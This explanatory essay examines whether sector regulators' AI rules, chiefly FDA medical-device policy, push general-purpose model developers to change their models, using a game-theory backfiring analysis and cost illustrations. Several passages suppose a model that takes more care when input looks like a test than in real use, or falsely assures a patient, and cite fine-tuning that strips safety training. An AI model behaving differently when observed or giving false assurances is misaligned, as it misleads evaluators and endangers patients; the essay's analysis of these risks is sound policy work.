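# Do sector regulators' AI rules change how general-purpose models are developed?

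## How general-purpose models reach regulated companies

A general-purpose model is a large AI model trained on broad data that can do many tasks, from drafting letters to writing software. Regulators often call it a foundation model. Model developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, train these models. Far more companies rent or download a model and build it into their own products and processes. Some of these companies make medical devices, lend money, fly aircraft or sell cars, and they answer to a sector regulator, which is an authority for one industry, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Such a company is called a downstream company because it gets the model from further up the supply chain.

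Sector regulators usually address their AI rules to downstream companies rather than to the model's developer. But a device maker that has to prove something about a model it did not train will eventually ask the developer for help, and if enough device makers, banks and carmakers make the same request, the developer may change its practices. This is a spillover, in which a rule that binds one company changes what another does. Because the same model may serve hospitals, law firms and schoolchildren, a spillover could in principle improve it for people whom no sector regulator protects, but the effect could also be limited to a clause in one customer's contract.

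### The supply chain

Suppose a company sells a symptom checker, an app that tells people how urgently they need care, and rents the model it runs on. A patient types that her chest has felt tight since the morning. The app adds the company's instructions before her words, and perhaps a passage from a medical reference work, then sends it all to a cloud platform where the model runs. The app checks the model's reply against a few fixed rules and tells the patient to go to an emergency department. That advice involves a developer that trained the model, a cloud platform that provided it, the company that built the app, which is the device maker, and a regulator that judges the device maker.

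*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), a policy article from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, also includes data suppliers, model hubs such as Hugging Face, and app stores in the supply chain, and notes that one company can fill several roles. A device maker that rents a model through Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Azure may have its contract with Amazon or Microsoft, so any question about how the developer trained the model has to go through a company that did not train it. The device maker is also one of many customers. The same article reports that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service grew from over 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year.

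How much a company can see of an AI system depends on how it gets the system. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) distinguishes systems that a company builds in-house, systems that call someone else's model through a programming interface, and systems that a supplier builds or adjusts for one customer. The symptom checker calls a model through an interface, so its maker sees only the inputs, the outputs and whatever the model's developer publishes.

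The closest real example is a diabetes app from the US company UpDoc. According to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, the FDA cleared the app in December 2025, and in June 2026 UpDoc announced it as the first cleared medical software in which patients interact directly with large language models, the kind of general-purpose model that works with text. Patients report their blood sugar by voice or chat. According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, the language model handles that conversation, while a locked algorithm calculates the insulin dose under a plan the patient's doctor has set. The FDA's decision summary lists these functions separately, as a "Conversation Service" and a "Clinical Service".

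*FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* (2026), from the consultancy blog IntuitionLabs, reports that an early version of UpDoc's product, from 2024, used OpenAI's GPT-4, through Microsoft's cloud, and Google models. This does not establish which models run in the cleared app. Because fixed code decides the dose, UpDoc has far less to prove about the language model, and so less reason to ask the model's developer for anything. IntuitionLabs adds that UpDoc's approved plan for future changes keeps the dosing logic deterministic. A sector rule can therefore heavily shape a product without changing the underlying model, because the downstream company can design the product around what it does not know about the model.

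### Why regulators address the downstream company

Medical device regulators check whether a finished device is safe and does what its maker claims for its intended patients. Financial supervisors check whether a bank controls its risks, including those from its suppliers (third-party risk management). Aviation authorities check whether an aircraft and its safety systems meet certification requirements. Vehicle authorities check whether cars meet safety requirements and whether defects in cars on the road call for a recall.

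In each case the law attaches to a product or a supervised firm, and a general-purpose model is neither. Symptom checkers show how much a product's regulatory status depends on its use. Under the UK government guidance *Appendix 1 symptom checkers*, software that lists every condition matching the user's symptoms in alphabetical order is unlikely to be a medical device, while software that indicates how likely each match is is likely to be one. Most symptom checkers that count as devices belong to class I, the lowest risk class, but one that allows direct diagnosis moves up to class IIa. All of these products could use the same rented model, so a regulator that looked only at the model could not tell them apart.

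The FDA reasons similarly in its latest discussion paper on the subject, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2026). The paper outlines a way to rate risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by how bad the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. Both depend on the product. Evaluation would cover the device as patients meet it, "and not the foundation model standing alone", according to a passage quoted in Eglovitch (2026), *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. This makes technical sense because the symptom checker's behaviour comes from the model together with the company's instructions, reference texts and filters, and a change to any of them can change the advice. The paper is not binding. The FDA says it is neither draft nor final guidance and leaves open whether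 the agency has the legal powers for what it discusses.

Expertise is another reason. According to Brown, Britain relies on existing sector regulators because the government judges them best placed to understand the context in which a company uses AI. A medicines regulator knows how much harm a missed heart attack can do, but it has less reason to know how a developer filters training data.

The company that carries the duty may be unable to fulfil it alone. Brown warns that some firms, perhaps small ones, will not have "the power, access or capability" to deal with every risk in what they sell. *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a summary by the health-law firm Hall Render, lists what a device maker may be unable to see in someone else's model: its training, its architecture, how the developer evaluated it, its limitations and its updates. Yet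 the model can determine when the device refuses to answer and which content rules it follows.

Groups representing hospitals and doctors are lobbying the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for devices that use generative AI, arguing that the makers of the tools are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). But the maker of the symptom checker is the company that sells the app, so shifting responsibility from doctors to toolmakers would not by itself make the firm that trained the model responsible.

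### What the company may want, and how far the developer may go

A downstream company with a regulator to satisfy may want three things from the developer.

Documentation is the simplest thing to ask a developer for. It covers what data the developer used, how it tested the model, and where the model is known to fail. Brown gives the example of a tool that looks for signs of lung cancer in X-rays and includes another company's voice recognition model for dictating doctors' comments. The UK medicines regulator assesses the whole tool for safety. The models inside come with data sheets and model cards, short standard descriptions of the data and the model, which the maker can provide if another regulator asks for them. The developer need not give its documentation to the customer. The FDA has suggested a device master file, a confidential file that a developer would submit to the agency for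 device makers to refer to.

Access for testing or audit goes further, because it lets the company or its regulator check what the developer has written. Access can mean running trials on a new version before it goes live, inspecting logs, or sending an auditor to the developer. The maker of the symptom checker can already test its own app as often as it likes, but it cannot find out from outside whether its test questions were in the training data. If they were, a good score would mean little.

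Promises about behaviour cover what the model will do, or at least when it will change. Hall Render advises device companies to review their controls over versioning, audit rights, update notices, service commitments and incident response. The FDA asks what contract terms and technical controls would let a device maker detect and respond to a model update, according to another law firm's summary, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A developer can fairly easily promise version pinning, which keeps a customer on one version of a model until the customer agrees to move. A promise that the model will never tell a patient with a heart attack to rest at home is harder to make, because a model can give different answers to nearly identical questions and no finite set of tests covers them all.

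The developer's answer to any of these requests can go to one of three depths.

- A concession to one customer changes a single relationship. The developer sends the symptom checker's maker a confidential test report, or gives it ninety days' notice of updates where others get thirty.
- A sector edition is a version, configuration or contract package that the developer sells only to one regulated industry. A "health" package might combine stricter data handling, a pinned version and a standard set of documents for regulators. The model inside may be exactly the one that everybody else uses.
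- A change to the shared model alters the underlying trained model that serves all customers. If device makers complained that the model invents drug interactions, and the developer retrained it to stop, a student asking about history might get fewer inventions too.

The type of request a customer makes doesn't determine how much the developer changes the model. A request for documentation can lead to a fix for every customer if the developer has to run a new test and finds a fault. But a developer can keep a promise about the model's behaviour by filtering one customer's traffic, without changing the model.

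### Accuracy, alignment and the test for spillover

Depth matters most for lasting dispositions of a model that matter in every use, such as honesty, accepting correction, or behaving the same when unobserved. These may be called alignment-relevant properties. They differ from accuracy on a task, which is how often the model gets a given kind of question right.

The first issue is honesty. The patient with the tight chest asks whether the app has taken her heart medication into account, but it never received a list of her medication. An honest answer would include that fact, while a dishonest one would assure her that everything had been considered. Both answers could correctly advise her to go to hospital, so a test that scores only the advice would rate them equally.

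A model may work carefully when its input looks like a test and less carefully when it looks like ordinary use. A medical device maker's benchmark would then show high accuracy that would not hold for patients. An honest model, which takes the same care in both settings, can still misjudge a rare rash because its training data included too few descriptions of it. More dermatology data would fix that problem without changing the model's honesty. A version of the model built for the medical sector can supply such data, so better medical scores are weak evidence that pressure from sector regulators has changed anything of wider importance.

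A change can be credited to spillover only if three conditions hold. First, the demand must trace back to a sector rule, for instance because a developer's contract repeats a regulator's wording or because customers cite the rule when they ask. Second, the developer must have changed something. Law firms' advice to request audit rights shows that lawyers expect a demand, but not how developers respond. Third, no other cause, such as a law that binds developers directly or ordinary customer demand, should explain the change equally well. Version pinning is a hard case because a device maker needs it for its regulator, but any software company whose product breaks after a model update would like it just as much. A contract term that gives a banking supervisor a right of inspection is much better evidence, because it is hard to think who else would want one.

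The evidence is also likely to be uneven. Companies announce sector editions because they want to sell them, while concessions to single customers are recorded in private contracts. A change to the shared model may be visible to everyone even though only people at the developer know its cause.

### Rules upstream or downstream

Regulators that want something from a developer could seek rules that bind it directly, instead of waiting for companies further down the supply chain to put pressure on it. Williams and colleagues weigh that choice for the EU and the UK, though they start from a different concern, that companies further down the chain can undo a developer's safety work. They cite research in which fine-tuning, a further round of training on a small dataset, cheaply removed a model's safety training, and other research in which fine-tuning on harmless data accidentally weakened that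 training.

Rules for companies that modify general-purpose models would let a regulator act directly when one of them makes a model more dangerous. But there are thousands of these companies, many are start-ups that would find compliance expensive, and they may lack the access needed to find or remove a risk. Rules for developers would apply to a few well-resourced companies, many of which already monitor use and restrict modifications. But if the rules covered only developers, the regulator could not act against a company that modifies a model harmfully, and developers might forbid useful modifications or monitor their customers too closely. Developers also cannot foresee everything others will do with their models, especially when anyone can download them. A third option is to rely on voluntary guidance and liability law.

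Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance at a minimum, duties on developers to allow for foreseeable modifications once lawmakers regulate models, and close monitoring of everyone else. Direct duties might later apply to companies that knowingly and significantly alter a model's safeguards, or that have other reasons to believe they have raised the risk to an unacceptable level. Those companies would have to register and show that the risk is acceptable or under control.

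The article covers only companies that modify a model. It counts the software a company wraps around a model as a modification, so the symptom checker is included, but a bank whose staff use an unmodified chatbot is not. The article touches on spillover in two places. The authors suggest that good guidance might help downstream companies "press for risk-relevant information from upstream developers". They also propose advising such companies to modify only models whose developers provide technical documentation, which would in effect make documentation a condition of purchase.

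They do not count on conditions of purchase being enough. They write that policymakers may need to regulate developers to make sure that downstream companies get the documentation, and the EU's AI Act already requires developers to share some information with the companies that build on their models. Their caution seems right, because a condition of purchase influences a developer only if losing the customer would hurt its business. A symptom-checker company that rents its model alongside 18,000 other organisations would do little harm by leaving.

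## When a duty on the buyer changes what the supplier does

A rule for downstream companies can also lead a developer to do less safety work, because those companies must now make up the difference. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) analyse this possibility in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* using game theory, the mathematics of how parties with different interests respond to one another. Laufer gives the example of food suppliers in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* If the law made restaurants inspect every ingredient but required nothing of large suppliers, the suppliers might relax their own checks because the restaurants would inspect the ingredients anyway.

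### The game

The players are a developer that makes a general-purpose model (the "generalist") and one or more downstream companies that adapt it to a field (the "domain specialists"). Two numbers, performance (α) and safety (β), describe the technology, and both start at zero. The game has four steps.

1. A regulator announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for the developer, the downstream company, both or neither.
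2. The developer pays to bring the technology to performance α₀ and safety β₀, or stays out.
3. The downstream company sees the result and pays to raise it further, to α₁ and β₁, or stays out.
4. The finished product earns revenue. The developer receives a share δ and the downstream company keeps the rest.

If either company stays out, both get nothing. In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, the two companies bargain over the share δ after the regulator announces the floors and before anyone invests. In the June 2025 revision, Laufer and colleagues treat δ as fixed for most of the analysis.

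Revenue rises in a straight line with final performance and safety. Costs rise with the square of the effort, so doubling the effort quadruples the cost. The developer pays a·α₀² + b·β₀² + 2k·α₀β₀. If k is positive, safety work makes performance more expensive, and if k is negative, work on either one makes the other less expensive. The downstream company pays only for what it adds, under a similar formula with its own coefficients.

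The logic is easier to follow with safety alone:

Developer's payoff = δ·r·β₁ − c₀·β₀²

Downstream company's payoff = (1 − δ)·r·β₁ − c₁·(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of final safety, and c₀ and c₁ determine how much safety costs each company.

The game is solved backwards, starting with the last move. The downstream company takes β₀ as given and adds safety until any further increase would cost more than it brings in. Without a floor, it adds (1 − δ)r/2c₁, however safe the model was when it arrived. If that isn't enough to meet its floor, it adds just enough to reach it, or stays out if doing so would lose money.

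The developer anticipates all this. Without a floor, each unit of safety it adds raises final safety by one unit, so it invests δr/2c₀. But once a floor θ on the downstream company determines final safety, an extra unit from the developer earns it no extra revenue and only saves its customer money. The developer's best plan is then to cut its effort to the lowest level at which the customer still takes part, which is θ − √((1 − δ)rθ/c₁), or zero if that is negative. It chooses between this and its original plan according to which earns more. Economists call the outcome a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain at any stage by choosing differently, given what the others do.

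### A weak floor, worked through

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the developer and the downstream company split the revenue equally. Without regulation, the developer invests 0.25, the downstream company adds 0.25, and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. If the regulator then requires only the downstream company to reach 0.49, the rule seems harmless because the product already exceeds that level.

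The developer can now invest nothing in safety. Its customer then has to raise safety from 0 to 0.49 alone, which costs 0.240. The customer's revenue is 0.245, so it stays in the market with almost no profit. The developer loses a little revenue but saves its whole safety budget, which leaves it better off. Final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. The table gives this case and two others, calculated from the paper's formulas.

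| Safety floor | Developer's safety level | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Downstream company's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 on the downstream company | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 on the downstream company | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 on the developer, 1 on the downstream company | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A drop of 0.01 is small, but with these numbers every floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers final safety. A floor of 0.38 lowers it by about a quarter, because the downstream company stops at 0.38. If the floor is below 0.375, the developer would lose more revenue than it saved, so it does not change its behavior.

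A floor can backfire even when the companies bargain over how to share revenue. In Laufer and colleagues' proof for the 0.49 floor, the companies choose the revenue share that maximises their combined payoff. The developer gets about 88% of the revenue and invests 0.245, nearly its old level, yet the product still reaches only 0.49 and the downstream company makes no profit. Floors also backfired in simulations that used two other standard ways of dividing the gains.

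The paper's opening example has one producer and three specialists in different fields. A safety floor of 1.2 that applies only to the specialists leaves two of the three products less safe than before and lowers total safety across the fields. In the June revision's redrawn figure, all three become less safe. Any product that becomes less safe must have started above the floor. These products become less safe because all three are built on the same general-purpose model, and its developer has put less into it. The floor could therefore reduce safety for users in fields where it had seemed irrelevant.

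The March version proves that, in the safety-only game, some floor will backfire whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. Laufer and colleagues later extended the proof to games with performance and safety, provided that each company would have invested in both without regulation. If the market rewarded only performance, the developer would have no voluntary safety work to withdraw.

### Stricter floors, and floors on both companies

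The third row of the table is the game's closest result to the spillover that sector regulators might hope for. At a floor of 1, the downstream company can't afford to do all the safety work itself. If the developer invested nothing, its customer would stay out of the market and the developer would earn nothing, so it invests 0.29, a little more than it would without any rule. With these numbers, the developer's investment passes the unregulated level once the floor exceeds roughly 0.93, which is nearly twice the safety of the unregulated product. If the floor is above 2, no one makes the product.

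A duty on the buyer leads the supplier to improve safety when the buyer would otherwise have to leave the market. A buyer that also earns money from its product's performance can bear more safety costs before it leaves, so the minimum safety standard would have to be even higher to change what the supplier does.

Floors on both companies produce the same final safety as the strict floor on one, but they divide the burden differently. Each company earns 0.25, more than without regulation. A voluntary agreement would not have achieved this. When its turn came, the downstream company would have earned more by adding less than it had promised, and the developer would have foreseen this and held back too. With binding floors, each can invest knowing that the other must meet its floor. Laufer and colleagues call regulation of this kind a commitment device, and they prove that small increases above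 the unregulated levels benefit both companies across a wide range of cases.

In the example with three specialists, a safety floor on the producer alone raises safety slightly in every field. Combining a floor of 0.8 for the producer with the floor of 1.2 for the specialists keeps that gain, makes the least safe product safer and avoids backfiring.

The developer earns 0.414 when a strict rule binds only its customers and 0.25 when the rule binds both it and them. A developer that publicly supports strict regulation of "uses" may therefore be supporting the arrangement that earns it the most.

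### How far the assumptions hold

Laufer writes that the model "is not a measure of any existing law". It would be hard to turn into one because a floor is weak if it lies at or below the level the companies would have reached without it, and nobody can observe that level once a rule applies. The game gives a reason to look for developers withdrawing effort, but it is not evidence that any of them has done so in response to medical or banking rules.

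Competition could weaken the backfiring effect. The game has one producer, so a downstream company that receives a poor model must repair it or give up. If there were several developers, the company could buy from one that had done more of the work. Switching is realistic for some companies, since an early version of UpDoc's diabetes app used models from both OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, according to the headline of Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. (An S-1 is the document a US company files before selling shares to the public.) Anthropic has committed billions to computing, so it has reason to worry about losing many customers.

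But competition between developers doesn't necessarily improve the shared model. In the June revision, Laufer and colleagues suggest that rival developers might tailor their investments to some fields and leave others to competitors. Hospitals could then get a better supplier while everyone else's model stayed the same. The revision also leaves open what happens when several downstream companies compete within one field.

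The game overstates the power of a single customer. In it, the developer earns nothing if the only specialist stays out, and this threat leads it to invest more under a strict floor. A symptom-checker company that is one of thousands of customers doesn't have that leverage. A developer would face a similar threat only if a rule made its model unusable for a whole sector at once.

The effect also depends on how the developer is paid. In the game, the developer takes a share of what the final product earns, so it gains when the product is safer. But many downstream companies pay by the amount of text they process, so the developer earns the same whether an answer is careful or careless. It has less reason to invest in safety for those customers, and so less investment to withdraw when a rule takes effect.

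Treating safety as a single number hides whether a downstream company can fix a given hazard, a distinction that matters more for alignment. The game lets that company pay to add whatever safety the developer left out. This is reasonable for some hazards. UpDoc, for example, used fixed code instead of the language model to handle the insulin dose. But no filter around a rented model can make it behave the same when unobserved. Suppose the downstream company can add no safety. In the numerical example, the unregulated product has a safety level of 0.25, all of it from the developer. Floors below 0.25 change nothing, while a floor of 0.4 on the downstream company forces the developer to reach 0.4 itself, since the product could not be sold otherwise. The floor therefore no longer backfires, and the downstream company's duty passes to the developer.

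This would help with alignment-relevant properties, which only the developer can do much about, if regulators could test for them. The game assumes that everyone has full information, so the regulator can measure final safety exactly and the downstream company can see what the developer has done. In practice, a company that rents a model sees far less. If the floor covers only what a product test can detect, a developer may meet it by improving the model's medical answers without making it more honest.

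Even a property that a regulator can measure may compete with performance. Laufer and colleagues simulated the full game with rules for specialists alone and found that the developer invested in performance and left the specialist to reach the safety floor. When safety and performance supported each other and both companies faced floors, both exceeded them. A developer therefore has most reason to improve properties that also make its model more useful to paying customers.

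Finally, the game assumes that the downstream company can only maintain or raise the safety of the model it receives. But fine-tuning can weaken the model's safeguards. The June revision acknowledges this problem in a footnote and leaves it for later work.

### Changing the model or selling an edition: an illustration

In the game, a developer offers one technology to every field. Real developers can also sell a sector edition, and the choice between the two depends on their relative costs. The rule below illustrates that choice and does not describe any company's actual procedure.

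A developer may lose regulated customers if it does not give them what their regulator requires. It compares the yearly profit it would lose with the yearly cost of offering a sector edition and the yearly cost of changing the shared model. The cost of changing the shared model includes any profit lost because other customers dislike the change, minus any gained because they like it. The developer picks the cheaper option, provided it costs less than the profit lost if the regulated customers leave. If neither option does, it offers a small concession or lets the customers go.

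Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. Every other number here is invented. Suppose medical device makers bring in 1% of that revenue, or $670 million a year, and half of it is profit. If the developer refused their request, a third of them, by revenue, would leave, and the developer would lose about $110 million in annual profit. A medical edition with its own documents, support staff and pinned version costs $40 million a year. Retraining and retesting the shared model costs $60 million. If the retrained model is also more hesitant and other customers spend 0.5% less as a result, the developer loses roughly another $165 million in profit.

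| Case | Changing the shared model | Sector editions | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other customers dislike the change | $225 million | $40 million | Edition |
| Other customers don't notice | $60 million | $40 million | Edition |
| Four sectors want the same change, and other customers don't notice | $60 million | $160 million | Shared model |
| Other customers like the change and spend 0.5% more | A gain of $105 million | $40 million | Shared model |

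If the medical share were 5% instead of 1%, about $560 million would be at stake, and the edition would still be cheaper. At 0.1%, only $11 million would be at stake, and the developer would not build even the edition. In this example, the developer responds only if the regulated market is large enough, and the cost of serving that market separately determines how extensive its response is.

The last row would not count as spillover, because the developer would make that change with no regulator involved.

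The cost of an edition also depends on what it contains. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models at most six months old. A device maker that wants to keep one version for three years would be asking the developer to keep running a model long after most of the developer's revenue had moved to newer ones. Each extra year of version pinning ties up computing capacity for fewer customers. An edition that combines the current model with documents and contract terms avoids that expense, so developers will probably prefer it wherever a regulator accepts it.

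### When rules spread through markets

Political scientists and lawyers have studied a similar choice in other industries. David Vogel named the "California effect" after the state whose strict car-emission standards spread to other parts of the United States. Anu Bradford's "Brussels effect" describes how companies apply EU rules worldwide because one global product is cheaper than two. Bradford lists several conditions for this effect, including a market too large to abandon, a regulator able and willing to enforce strict rules, and a product that is costly to split into regional versions. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied this reasoning to the EU's AI rules in 2022.

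Sector rules reach model developers less directly than the rules in Bradford's account, where the company that must obey a rule also decides whether to extend it to all its customers. A medical device rule applies to the device maker, which may comply by redesigning its product without asking the model developer to change anything. Bradford's conditions become relevant only if a demand reaches the developer.

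It then matters how early in development the change must be made. Training a second large model just for hospitals would be extremely expensive, while giving hospitals a stricter filter, a longer contract or different standing instructions costs little. Developers can meet most of what sector regulators ask for with adjustments like these, without training a separate model. A demand that the developer account for its training data is harder to confine to one sector, since all versions of a model share that history. But the developer can still answer it with a document for one customer, without changing the training.

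The Washington Examiner opinion article *The high price of regulating AI* argues that fast-moving and divergent state AI laws force companies either to build the most restrictive rules into every product or to split the US market into separate releases. It objects to both outcomes and treats the first as accidental national regulation. Someone who wants sector rules to improve the shared model would welcome the first outcome, but the article gives no reason to expect it over the second, and separate releases are often cheaper for AI models.

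### Why downstream companies may ask for upstream rules

A more hopeful argument starts from what downstream companies want. In *Global AI Governance*, a two-part essay on the Oxford Business Law Blog, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer distinguish a few "developer states", mainly the United States and China, from "deployer states", where businesses adapt other people's models. They argue that deployers clearly gain from regulation of model providers, because deployers would get safer and more rigorously vetted models and would share liability instead of carrying it alone. They also see a growing gap between the interests of model providers and deployers.

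The game supports this argument. The downstream company makes no profit when it alone faces a strict floor, but its payoff rises to 0.25 when the developer faces a floor too. A device maker therefore has a financial reason to want its supplier regulated, apart from any concern for patients.

Deployers are also easier to regulate. Hacker and colleagues expect many small and medium-sized firms to build AI applications, rather than a few giants that could resist a regulator. Companies that follow the rules have a reason to make sure their competitors do too, so governments can draw on private enforcement as well as their own inspectors.

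The same fragmentation makes deployers weak customers. The essay recognises that regulating developers from abroad is much harder and that deployers cannot mitigate every risk themselves. It suggests that states build up their purchasing power for AI, though the authors are unsure that this would work. They put more weight on coalitions in international standards bodies, where each national member usually has one vote.

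A shared standard would help with the problem in the cost table. If medical, financial, aviation and vehicle regulators each set slightly different requirements, a developer can make four editions of its model. If they all refer to the same test of whether a model reports its uncertainty honestly, changing the shared model once may be cheaper. But standards can also gain legal force over developers directly. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows a recognised standard is presumed to comply with the law. A developer that changed its model for that reason would be responding to its own legal duty, with little influence from its customers' regulators.

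## Medical devices: documentation about the underlying model

In the game by Laufer and colleagues, a duty on the buyer improves the supplier's work only when the buyer cannot fulfil it alone and would otherwise leave the market. US medical device law places a heavy duty on the buyer, here the device maker, which has to prove that its product is safe and effective. Whether that duty affects the model developer depends on how much the device maker can prove by testing its own product.

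### What the FDA judges

Most moderate-risk medical devices reach the US market through a 510(k), an application in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new type of low- or moderate-risk device can take the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials. On every route, the burden of proof is on the maker and applies to the finished device in its intended use.

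A device maker keeps that burden when it buys a part from another firm. If an infusion pump's battery fails, the pump's maker has to answer for it, even if another firm made the battery. The FDA takes the same view of rented models. The agency "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", according to its August 2026 discussion paper, as quoted in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that takes AI devices through FDA review.

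In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA uses "model" only for the mathematical construct that turns new data into a prediction, and "AI-enabled device" for the whole product. The draft includes a table of recommended documents and an example model card. A company that trained its own model on scans from a few hospitals can fill in the card from its own records. If the company instead builds on another developer's general-purpose model, it can describe its own product but has to repeat what the developer has published about how the model was made, or leave gaps.

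Few cleared devices have raised this problem so far. The trade news site MedTech Dive reported in August 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, but that most do not use generative AI. Public records also contain little information about the models these devices use. According to Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (software as a medical device), only two 510(k) summaries mentioned "foundation model" as of 1 May 2026. Both were for Aidoc products that flag suspicious findings on CT scans, and Aidoc built the model itself.

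FDA rules already give device makers a legal reason to ask model developers for notice of updates. Since February 2026, the agency's quality rules for device makers have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard. Under its purchasing clause, a maker should, where applicable, have a written agreement that the supplier will give notice before making changes that affect the agreed requirements. Because the agreement is expected only where applicable, the maker has some flexibility if the developer refuses, and the rules do not bind the developer.

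### What a rented model hides

At an FDA advisory committee meeting on generative AI in November 2024, participants said that models not made by the device manufacturer were a particular challenge. According to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), committee members wanted applications to include standardised data sheets and estimates of uncertainty for both the data and the model.

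Training data matters to a device maker mainly because it may contain the questions used to test the model. The FDA's discussion paper lists this problem, called contamination, as a weakness of public medical benchmarks, along with saturation (most models already score near the top) and a poor match with real patients. The maker can avoid contamination by writing new questions and keeping them private. This costs more than using a public benchmark, and the questions still pass through the developer's or the cloud platform's servers, so the contract should forbid anyone to train on them. With these precautions, the maker can produce sound evidence without knowing what the developer trained the model on.

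A developer's list of known failures is harder to replace. The developer may have found that its model loses track of earlier statements in long conversations or misreads certain dialects. The maker of a symptom checker could discover these faults only by testing long conversations and those dialects. The FDA's proposed ten-element benchmarking scheme would prompt makers to look for such faults, but the developer's list would still save them time and alert them to faults they had not thought of.

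If a model takes more care when its input looks like a test, a device maker would not discover this by asking it new questions, however many it asked. The developer has a better chance because it can examine the model's internal workings and training history. So the information most relevant to alignment is also the hardest for device makers to produce themselves.

### The discussion paper of August 2026

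The FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on 18 August 2026. The 30-page paper contains 26 numbered questions for the public. It is neither guidance nor a proposal, and the FDA says it sets out no expectations, even proposed ones, about evidence in future applications.

Formal policy may be months or years away. Covington compares the paper with the FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices, published in 2019. That paper led to an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance documents followed some years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual decisions. Device makers may therefore learn what the FDA wants to know about a rented model from reviewers' questions about particular applications, long before guidance appears.

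The higher a product ranks on the paper's risk grid, the more its maker would have to prove. Among the FDA examples that Innolitics gives, advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low. Advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain ranks high, as does advice on adjusting long-acting insulin, even though the software only supplies information in both cases. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not lower the rating. The symptom checker that answers a patient with a tight chest would be among the products that need the strongest evidence.

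For the model inside the device, the agency is considering a separate and voluntary arrangement.

### The device master file

Makers of plastics and coatings already use device master files. The supplier sends its formula to the FDA in confidence, then writes a letter allowing a particular device maker to refer to the file. The FDA's reviewer can read the formula while assessing the device without the device maker seeing it.

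The FDA asks whether the same programme could work for general-purpose models. The model's developer or a platform that provides the model could submit a file, and any device maker with the file holder's permission could then refer to it in its own application. Letting platforms file would matter for device makers that rent a model through a cloud company, although the platform may not know how the developer trained the model. Hall Render expects shared files to reduce duplicate submissions and make reviews more consistent when several devices use the same model.

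The table lists the main information that the FDA suggests for the file, according to Innolitics and Hall Render, next to what a device maker could find out on its own.

| Information in the file | What the maker of a rented-model device can find out alone |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Only what the developer publishes |
| Origin of the training data | Only what the developer publishes |
| Known limitations and failures in health care | Failures that its own tests happen to reveal |
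| Results for different groups of patients | Much of this, by testing its own device |
| Safety guardrails | How they affect answers, but not the rules behind them |
| Commitments to give notice of updates | Nothing, unless the contract contains them |
| Availability of audit logs | Its own records of inputs and outputs |

A master file would not authorise the model for any medical use. Applied Clinical Trials (2026), a trade publication, reports that each device's sponsor, the company applying to the FDA, would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently. This follows from the finished-device principle. A file showing that a model answers questions about rashes well would not establish that it can advise on insulin, and another company's instructions could make the same model much worse at both.

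Under the arrangement, the device maker would rely on a document it had never read, yet remain liable for the risks described in it. The arrangement would also create a new, direct line between the FDA and the developer. FDA reviewers already raise gaps in a master file with the company that holds it, and they could likewise question the developer if they had doubts about a model's guardrails. But the developer could decline to answer and withdraw from the arrangement, leaving the device maker to find another way to satisfy the FDA.

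In Question 25, the FDA acknowledges this weakness, noting that developers may have "limited incentive to disclose" and asking what would make a voluntary file useful. The developer would pay to prepare the file and keep it current. It would also hand over trade secrets and perhaps make commitments about updates that constrain its engineers. In return, it would keep or win some medical customers, who probably account for a small part of its revenue.

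A developer that describes its model as a general tool may also worry about documents that make it look like a medical one, and so have reason to avoid them, because intended use helps decide what legally counts as a medical device. The FDA has said that a file would not authorise the model, but that does not entirely remove the concern, since the suggested contents include supported uses and results on medical benchmarks.

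Innolitics is more hopeful. It thinks developers could use disclosure to set themselves apart, because those who publish summaries of their training data make their customers' devices easier to clear. It also reports that FDA staff suggested the master file programme for a general-purpose model during a consultation in 2024. The programme already exists, so a developer could file without waiting for new policy. If one large developer filed and its customers got through review faster, its competitors would have a commercial reason to follow.

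Even then, the result might be modest. The FDA has in mind the information in model cards and system cards, which many developers publish with each release. A developer could meet much of the request by sending the agency what is already on its website. The additions would be the origin of the training data and the commitments about updates. Both would be voluntary documentation, and neither would require the developer to change the shared model.

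### When the developer changes the model

After a device maker tests one version of a model, the developer may announce a replacement or adjust the filters around the model without telling anyone. Either change can alter the advice patients receive, even if the device maker has not changed its own code or agreed to the update.

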